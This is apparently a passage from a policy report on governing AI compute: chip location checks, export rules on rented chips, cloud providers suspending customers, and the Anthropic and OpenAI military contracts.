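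Regulators could depend less on sellers if they could check where a chip is after the sale. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device tracks the box, so it is useless once somebody unpacks the chip. Satellite navigation doesn't solve the problem either, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

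The leading alternative uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature proves which chip answered, and the time limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) comes from at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables take detours and equipment needs time to respond. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster through the fibre. Radio signals do travel faster, at about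 300,000 km per second, so a regulator who suspected a radio link would have to read the same 10 milliseconds as up to 1,500 km.

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. If the chip replies to the server within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 km away and can't be in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Malaysia but also part of southern China. The slow reply fails to rule China out, but it doesn't prove that anybody moved the chip, since a congested network would have the same effect. The method therefore needs servers close to the data centres it checks.

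The think tank IAPS helped develop the idea, and its *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Transformer cites IAPS's estimates of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which would come to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Updating the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, would add less than $1 million.

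### CSET's assessment of costs and limits

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They compared ways of locating chips: inspections in person, by post and by video; inventory software; and geolocation by satellite navigation, by timing signals and by mapping the networks a chip connects to. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timing signals and in-person inspections met all four criteria.

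A simulation of more than 10 million scenarios compared the costs of inspections and timing checks. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. That makes sense, because a timing check can show BIS that a chip isn't responding, but BIS would still need to send someone to look for it.

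CSET estimates that a global system would need between 39 and 500 servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). At IAPS's price, they would cost between about $1 million and $12.5 million a year, far less than the $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case. Choosing how the chip should sign its replies is harder. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option, while building the function into new hardware is the most secure but leaves out every chip already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

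CSET estimates that timing checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to place most chips in the right country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A timing check also can't identify who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents one in Malaysia would pass. Some controlled chips lack the secure hardware that the method needs, and a well-resourced opponent might be able to fake a chip's location. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

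Chips that don't respond to tracking checks would be a particular problem. Suppose exporters track a million chips, smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, and 3 percent of the rest are offline for repair or in storage. About 40,000 chips won't respond, and three-quarters of those will be where they should be. Investigators would do better to look for large groups of chips that stop responding at the same time and stay offline.

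The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that tracking could make chips less secure. The signing would happen in a protected area of the chip that customers also use to keep their data confidential. Opening that area to outside messages could give hackers a way in, and they could also attack the timing servers. A flaw in the protected area is the more serious risk because it could expose customers' data, while an attack on the servers would mainly leave BIS without locations for a while. R Street doesn't estimate how likely either is, so its argument supports independent security testing more than abandoning tracking.

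### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By early December it had not become law, but negotiators were considering it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

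Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably detect diversion of exported chips within a year of the act becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS when the mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be. The original bill allowed only 180 days for both. The department could demand stronger mechanisms later, but perhaps not until four years after the act became law.

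Under the text, the department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of timing signals. Rehman points out that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can bring the chips back for the day. This weakness matters more than the deadlines, because an exporter that would rather not know where its chips are could choose the method least likely to reveal their location.

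Chip companies have opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this.

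Nvidia has since started to do some of it voluntarily. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refused. Mills adds that a company can enrol without automatically sharing its location data with Nvidia or the US government. The tool therefore does little to expose companies that hide where their chips are, though it helps honest companies prove their chips' location.

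### Chinese chips as a substitute

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese makers' share reached 41 percent. Mills concludes that the export controls sped up this shift. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost fourteenfold, to $4.73 billion, between late 2023 and late 2025, and expects China to become independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market.

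Market share shows which companies sell to Chinese buyers, but not how much computing power those buyers get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 total would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

Huawei's main problem is memory. About a third of its 2026 chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as China makes that year, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites Huawei's weakness as a reason for the United States to keep its export controls. The shortage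 has also affected Chinese developers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of a model by DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies.

Both sides can be right, since the controls can bring Huawei more customers while limiting how many chips it can make for them. Epoch AI's figures are the better guide to what China can do with AI in the next few years, and they suggest that the controls still constrain it. The controls would constrain a company less if it only wanted to run finished models. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak calculating speed of Huawei's 950DT, but only twice the memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read stored data, and it often limits how fast a model produces text. If the Huawei chip costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar.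 But for now, Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs a year.

It is harder to say how much of China's chip industry exists because of the controls. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and relaxing the controls hasn't changed its course. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that Washington's decision to allow H200 sales would help Chinese AI firms in the short term but did not appear to alter China's push for its own chips. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). China may have learned from the controls not to rely on American chips, in which case lifting the controls now would not undo that effect.

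### How the chip controls do on the five tests

| Test | Ban on new chipmaking tools | Ban on servicing tools | Chip export licences | Location checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Complete for EUV, with Dutch cooperation | High if allies join | High for direct sales, much lower through middlemen | Only chips that can sign a reply and are online |
| Time to effect | Years | Probably months to years | Immediate for new purchases, years for chips already bought | Quick detection, but the chip keeps working |
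| Selectivity | A country's whole chip industry | A factory, whatever its chips are for | A buyer or country, but not a use | One chip, but not its user |
| Substitution | Probably after 2030 for advanced lithography | Stored parts and local engineers | Smuggled chips now, Huawei's in part | Older chips without the feature |
| Accountability | US and allied governments | US and allied governments | BIS, with appeals inside the Commerce Department | Commerce Department and the exporter |

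These controls work best against anyone who needs many new chips every year. Frontier AI developers do, because the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. An army or weapons laboratory that needs only a few hundred chips is much harder to stop. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Purchases that small could continue even if the authorities broke up every large smuggling ring.

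Controls are poorly targeted at every step. A licence officer can turn down a military laboratory but cannot control what an approved buyer later does with a chip. A ban on servicing chipmaking equipment would also affect chips for cars and washing machines if the same equipment makes them. Location checks can single out individual chips, but acting on the results requires a second control, such as refusing the owner's next order or disabling the chip remotely.

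These controls also expose the United States to retaliation. China responded to earlier trade restrictions by cutting off rare-earth minerals and magnets, and the US commerce secretary said that Washington had to resume some Nvidia sales to restore supplies, according to SemiAnalysis. Trading chip licences for minerals may be sensible, but it gives exporters and allies less reason to believe that the licences are about security. The Dutch government, for example, would have to ask ASML to give up billions in sales for a policy that Washington might bargain away.

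## Cloud providers: identifying, monitoring and suspending customers

A cloud company deals with its customers for as long as they rent its chips, whereas a chipmaker loses track of a chip after selling it. The cloud company knows who pays the bill, sees how many chips are running and can end the service within minutes.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The proposal gives providers four roles:

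- As securers, they protect customers' models and data from theft, and their own data centres from intruders.
- As record keepers, they store information about who rented what, so that an investigator can reconstruct events later.
- As verifiers, they check claims, such as who a customer is or how much compute it used to train a model.
- As enforcers, they limit or end the service of a customer who breaks the rules.

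A cloud provider can encrypt a customer's work so thoroughly that even its own engineers can't read it. This protects the customer from a dishonest employee of the provider, but it also makes it harder for the provider to check what the customer says about the work.

Much of the technology for these roles already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use and found that fifteen rest on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. This doesn't show that the controls themselves are ready. For example, a billing meter that works well for invoices may be easy to fool if the customer has a reason to do so.

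### One account from sign-up to suspension

Suppose a software firm registered in Singapore wants to rent AI chips. The provider first runs a know-your-customer check, which means asking for the company's registration, directors, owners and means of payment, and comparing the names with sanctions lists. A serious check also traces who owns the firm's owners.

American rules already require some of this from certain chip buyers. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for an export licence to show that the recipient will screen its remote users, and to list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

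The Singapore firm passes and rents 200 chips, and the provider's billing meters start recording its use.

In the fourth month, the firm asks for 4,000 chips with fast connections between them, and a company in another country starts paying the bill. The provider's software raises an alert. Neither change proves anything, since successful start-ups grow quickly and often find foreign investors.

An employee then investigates. They can ask the firm who uses the chips and why, look up who owns the new payer, and check which network addresses people log in from, though a determined customer can disguise those. The employee normally can't open the customer's files, because the contract forbids it or encryption prevents it.

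If the answers are poor, the provider can refuse the extra chips, stop the jobs already running, or block all access. It should keep the stored data for a while so that it can restore the account if it has made a mistake. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, refusing or cutting off 4,000 chips would lose the provider $192,000 a day in revenue.

### What usage records show

A provider can learn a good deal without reading any content.

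| Record | What the provider can infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Who signed the contract and who pays | Whether they act for somebody else |
| Chip-hours | The size of the job | How much of the work was useful |
| Traffic between chips | Whether the chips work together, as in training | What they are training |
| Traffic leaving the data centre | Whether the system serves many outside users | Who the users are and what they ask |
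| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy or idle | Why they are busy |

These records don't show the purpose of a computation. A company transcribing help-desk calls and an intelligence agency transcribing intercepted calls would both store a lot of audio and run speech-recognition software on it. The provider might tell them apart by the customer's name, but not by the chips' activity.

Identity checks are also harder when customers use a finished model than when they train one. A training customer is usually a large organisation that rents many chips for weeks. A finished model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in practice how customer checks should work in this case. One person can spread requests over many accounts. Inspecting each request would catch more misuse, but it would intrude much more on users' privacy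 than recording the size of a training run.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Regulators often define large AI models by the number of calculations that went into training them. A provider can estimate that number from its own records:

total calculations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed used for the model's arithmetic. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

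Suppose a customer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) calculations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 90 days is about 7.78 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 calculations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This customer would pass that threshold after about 29 days, so a provider monitoring the account could raise the issue before training ended.

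The provider knows the exact number of chips and the time, but has to guess the utilisation. At 25 percent the total would be 1.9 × 10^25, and at 50 percent it would be 3.8 × 10^25. If the customer used 8-bit numbers, the peak speed would double, and the total could too. The customer may also have spent some of the 90 days on failed experiments. These uncertainties matter little for a run this far above the 10^25 threshold, but a provider couldn't say with confidence whether a run close to the threshold had crossed it.

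The error is larger when a customer splits the work between providers. If the customer rented a quarter of the chips from each of four providers, each would calculate a total of about 7.7 × 10^24 operations and find nothing to report. Training one model across four companies' data centres at once is slow and difficult, but the customer could instead train it in stages, using a different provider for each. Only an authority that collected all four providers' records could calculate the full total.

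The threshold may also be a poor guide to what a model can do. Ansari describes how a developer can make up for less training by letting the finished model reason for longer or try each problem many times. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 calculations of training might need only 10^24. The provider's estimate would be correct, but the model would be more capable than its training suggested.

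### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For years, American export law barely regulated the renting of computers. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in another country. By early 2026, Tang and Tran described remote access as "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

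An interim final rule closes much of that path. It was published and took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule works by regulating the chips inside the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

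The rule applies to foreign operators as well as American exporters. Suppose a Malaysian data centre operator bought chips to serve local banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese company. That change of use can require a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because it has no exemption for products with only a small American component.

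"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the capacity at Abilene. At 40 percent utilisation, a customer with 760 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

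The rule counts capacity across several sites together if the operator networks them to work as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. That setup would be awkward for training a large model but would work well for running finished ones, since each site can handle requests on its own. The rule is therefore likely to restrain training more than inference. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule's text identifies training as the activity it is meant to undermine.

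Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters mainly to operators that want more chips.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American parent can avoid this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones there.

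The rule doesn't seem to cover chips in the United States, because renting those out involves no shipment abroad. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advises cloud companies to prepare for closer checks on customers and for documenting individual transactions.

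### Can BIS enforce it?

The rule, like ordinary chip licences, depends on what companies know about their customers. Under US export law, a company that deliberately avoids finding out can still count as knowing.

Megaspeed's contracts show how hard it can be for even an honest company to identify the real user. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in computing deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, a name that appears often in the records, is the Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its agreements cover computing capacity through 2028. The records also include about $300 million in cloud contracts between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, so someone who saw only one of those contracts would have seen a Singaporean company doing business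 with a Malaysian one.

At a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a building that belongs to the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. YTL would naturally have known its tenant better than its tenant's customer. A know-your-customer duty that stops at the next link would miss Alibaba entirely. (Renting from either company was not in itself illegal for Alibaba under the old BIS position, though Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements.)

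Host governments may help only reluctantly, since a country whose data-centre industry relies on Chinese customers has little reason to look for them. Malaysia is preparing an advisory for its data-centre operators, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns that the rule could hurt projects that depend on Chinese demand.

BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may not be fully committed to it either. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, called this unprecedented and concluded that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had resisted "to the bitter end". The treasury secretary had also accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed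 for months.

It will also be hard to tell whether the rule works. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the government hasn't published its evidence for choosing each of the five countries, or shown how much of the problem new licences would solve compared with better enforcement of the old ones. A fall in declared Chinese rentals could mean that the customers had left or had found better intermediaries.

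### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

The best-known case of a cloud company withdrawing service from a military customer began with a news investigation in August 2025. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes.

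Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, it said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a second review with help from an outside law firm.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI. Smith said that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service prohibit. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, contracts and messages between employees, and did not open the customer's files. They found evidence of Azure storage in the Netherlands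 and of AI use, and this evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain without breaking its privacy promises.

Microsoft could therefore confirm a specific allegation from its records, but could not have identified the problem from them alone. It had records of the storage and AI use all along, but only people who knew the purpose could make sense of them.

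By the time Microsoft acted, the recordings had probably gone. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that it planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Moving that much is quite practical for a large customer. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, it would take about a week:

8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days.

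Seven weeks passed between the article and the withdrawal. Microsoft could have frozen the account on the first day, but it would have been acting against a government based on a newspaper report it hadn't checked.

An Israeli official said the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. Israel would probably say that anyway, but the early transfer makes it believable. Microsoft also left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place, including cybersecurity work. It ended its part in one surveillance system and may have made the work more expensive for a time, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

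### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies and citizens can face penalties for providing services to someone on the sanctions list.

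In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that Khan had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

The two accounts conflict less than the argument about them suggests, since Khan lost an account and the court kept its service. They leave unclear whether Microsoft disconnected Khan or the court did so itself to protect everybody else's access. The result for Khan was the same either way, but the difference matters for other organisations because a provider that lets the customer remove one person is using less power than one that intervenes in the customer's system directly.

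In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. By then the United States had also put several of the court's judges on its sanctions list. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

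### Privacy, due process and who gives the order

Microsoft could cut off either customer with much the same tools, but people who welcomed one of these decisions often objected to the other. Microsoft itself decided that Unit 8200 had broken its terms and withdrew services, whereas Khan lost his account because a government had sanctioned him for doing a job that most European governments support.

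If Microsoft routinely searched its customers' files, it might have discovered the phone recordings years earlier. But it could also have read the ICC's evidence, including the names of witnesses, and a US court might have ordered the company to hand them over. A provider can't promise to search only the accounts that deserve it, because it doesn't know which ones do until it looks.

Usage records do not show what a customer is using the computing for, but employees, journalists and victims can report it, and the provider can then check that specific claim against its own records. This depends on somebody being willing to leak, so it is more likely to expose a large programme with many staff than a small one.

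Neither customer could appeal to an independent body before losing service. Unit 8200 had little need to, because its government could negotiate with Microsoft directly and take its business elsewhere. A small company would have neither option. Appealing to Microsoft would not have helped Khan, because Microsoft had no power to lift the sanctions.

### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that a country or region can keep running, and keep private, without the consent of a foreign government. European interest in sovereign clouds grew sharply after the ICC case, but the market is hard to change. According to Synergy Research Group, European providers had about 15 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent.

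The American companies have tried to keep these customers. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would go to court against any order to suspend its services in Europe, and would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with its own staff and management in the EU.

These arrangements would help with a sudden cut-off, but less with a long one. With a copy of the code, a European partner could keep existing services running, but it would have to find and repair security flaws in a huge body of software its engineers hadn't written, much as Iran had to maintain F-14s without Grumman. New AI chips would still come mainly from American companies.

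They also don't fully solve the privacy problem. American law can oblige a US company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate committee under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent.

Moving to European suppliers is most realistic for email and documents. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, for example, had moved about 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software by October 2025. Replacing rented AI capacity is much harder because doing so takes tens of thousands of scarce chips. A court can replace Microsoft's word processor within a year or two, but it would still need American companies if it wants to search its evidence with a leading AI model.

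### How cloud controls do on the five tests

| Test | One provider suspends an account | The November 2026 rule | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft and the ICC prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | That provider's machines only | Large clusters of controlled chips abroad, if the operator knows the customer | Some of Microsoft's services | One person's account |
| Time to effect | Minutes after the decision, but possibly months to notice a problem | Immediate for new chips, up to 90 days for existing services | Seven weeks after the news report | Within about three months of the sanctions |
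| Selectivity | One customer, but usually all its work | By the parent company's home country, whatever the work | Certain services for one unit | One official, though it alarmed the whole court |
| Substitution | Days for a small job, much longer for thousands of connected chips | Smuggled or Chinese chips, and rentals below the limit | Data moved within days, reportedly bound for Amazon | Proton for email, then openDesk for the court |
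| Accountability | The provider, under its contract | BIS, with public comment only after the rule took effect | Microsoft, under its own terms | The US president, through sanctions |

As Kraakman's conditions suggested, cloud controls work best against large training runs by customers without their own data centres. But Ansari found no adequate control on models in use against a highly capable state running its own service.

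The provider also needs to know who its customer is. The ICC used its own name and had a public list of officials, so sanctions could target one of them without any investigation. Alibaba got its capacity through companies with other names in two countries, and it took leaked records to connect them. Unless identity checks reach the real user, providers will find it easiest to cut off the customers that don't hide their identity.

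## Military AI contracts: where the model runs and who updates it

Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, which belongs to a foreign army with no authority over the company. In 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to keep their own country's military from using their AI models in autonomous weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI got a contract with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, while the government blacklisted Anthropic.

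### The two arrangements

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

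Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the monitoring software couldn't block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon's deadline for agreement passed on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI reached its own deal.

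OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes several safeguards, including that the model runs only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs its own safety software there, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. The contract also sets limits, and OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke them.

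| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partner companies' platforms, including cloud services | Cloud only |
| Safeguards the supplier runs during use | None | Classifiers and other safety software |
| What the supplier can see | No prompts or risk scores | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI |
| Contract terms on weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
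| Contract terms on surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |

OpenAI has more technical control than the other company because OpenAI itself operates the safeguards in the data centre. The cloud alone doesn't explain the difference, since both companies' models could run in a data centre.

### What cloud-only deployment rules out

OpenAI argues that its model can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need edge deployment. Some weapons do need it. A drone whose radio link has been jammed can't send pictures to a data centre, so any model that picks its targets has to run on board. Some defensive weapons also have to respond too quickly to rely on a remote model. A rocket flying at 300 metres per second would travel 900 metres while a gun waited three seconds for an answer.

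Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the computer that makes its decisions is elsewhere.

Suppose a drone circles above a road and sends a picture to a data centre every few seconds. The cloud model identifies a truck as a missile launcher, and a program passes the truck's position to the drone, which attacks. No human has intervened since the launch. If the exchange takes three seconds and the truck is moving at 15 metres per second, it will have moved 45 metres by the time the drone receives the position. The drone would therefore need tracking software for its final approach. This software, which some drones in Ukraine already have, would only have to follow the target that the cloud model chose.

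Fixed targets are even easier for a cloud model to handle. It could search satellite images for fuel depots and send their coordinates to cruise missiles before launch. The search could take an hour, and the missiles would not need a connection to the model in flight.

OpenAI's argument therefore holds for weapons that must identify new targets without a connection or within a fraction of a second. It doesn't hold for connected weapons, so OpenAI has to rely on its other safeguards to keep its model from choosing their targets.

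### How far the other safeguards go

OpenAI's classifiers could block requests for targets, whereas Anthropic had no way to block them once Claude Gov was in use. But a classifier may have no information about how an answer will be used. A request to find missile launchers in a photograph looks much the same whether an analyst will check the result or a program will forward it to a drone. Requests arriving every three seconds, day and night, would suggest that a program was sending them, but an intelligence agency that sorts its photographs automatically would produce the same pattern.

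OpenAI's cleared staff may know more about the systems that use the model. OpenAI says they are "in the loop", but it describes them as helping the government and improving the safeguards over time, which is different from approving each action. An engineer might notice a team connecting the model to a weapon, but probably only if they were working with that team.

OpenAI's stated principle rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract bars the technology from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so the Pentagon could argue that a weapon its senior officials had approved was outside the contract's ban.

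OpenAI says later changes in policy won't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. But in the passage OpenAI published, the directive's date appears in a sentence about testing weapons, and the sentence about human control has no date. This could matter because in June the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

The surveillance terms also leave some room for interpretation. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it has bought. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But a system could still collect information about Americans unintentionally while analysing foreign intelligence.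 Anthropic had warned in its own negotiations that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account of a classified system, which outsiders can't easily check. If that account is accurate, OpenAI has a better chance than Anthropic had of noticing and quickly stopping a forbidden use, although its contract forbids less.

### The Pentagon's fear of a veto

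On 24 February the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

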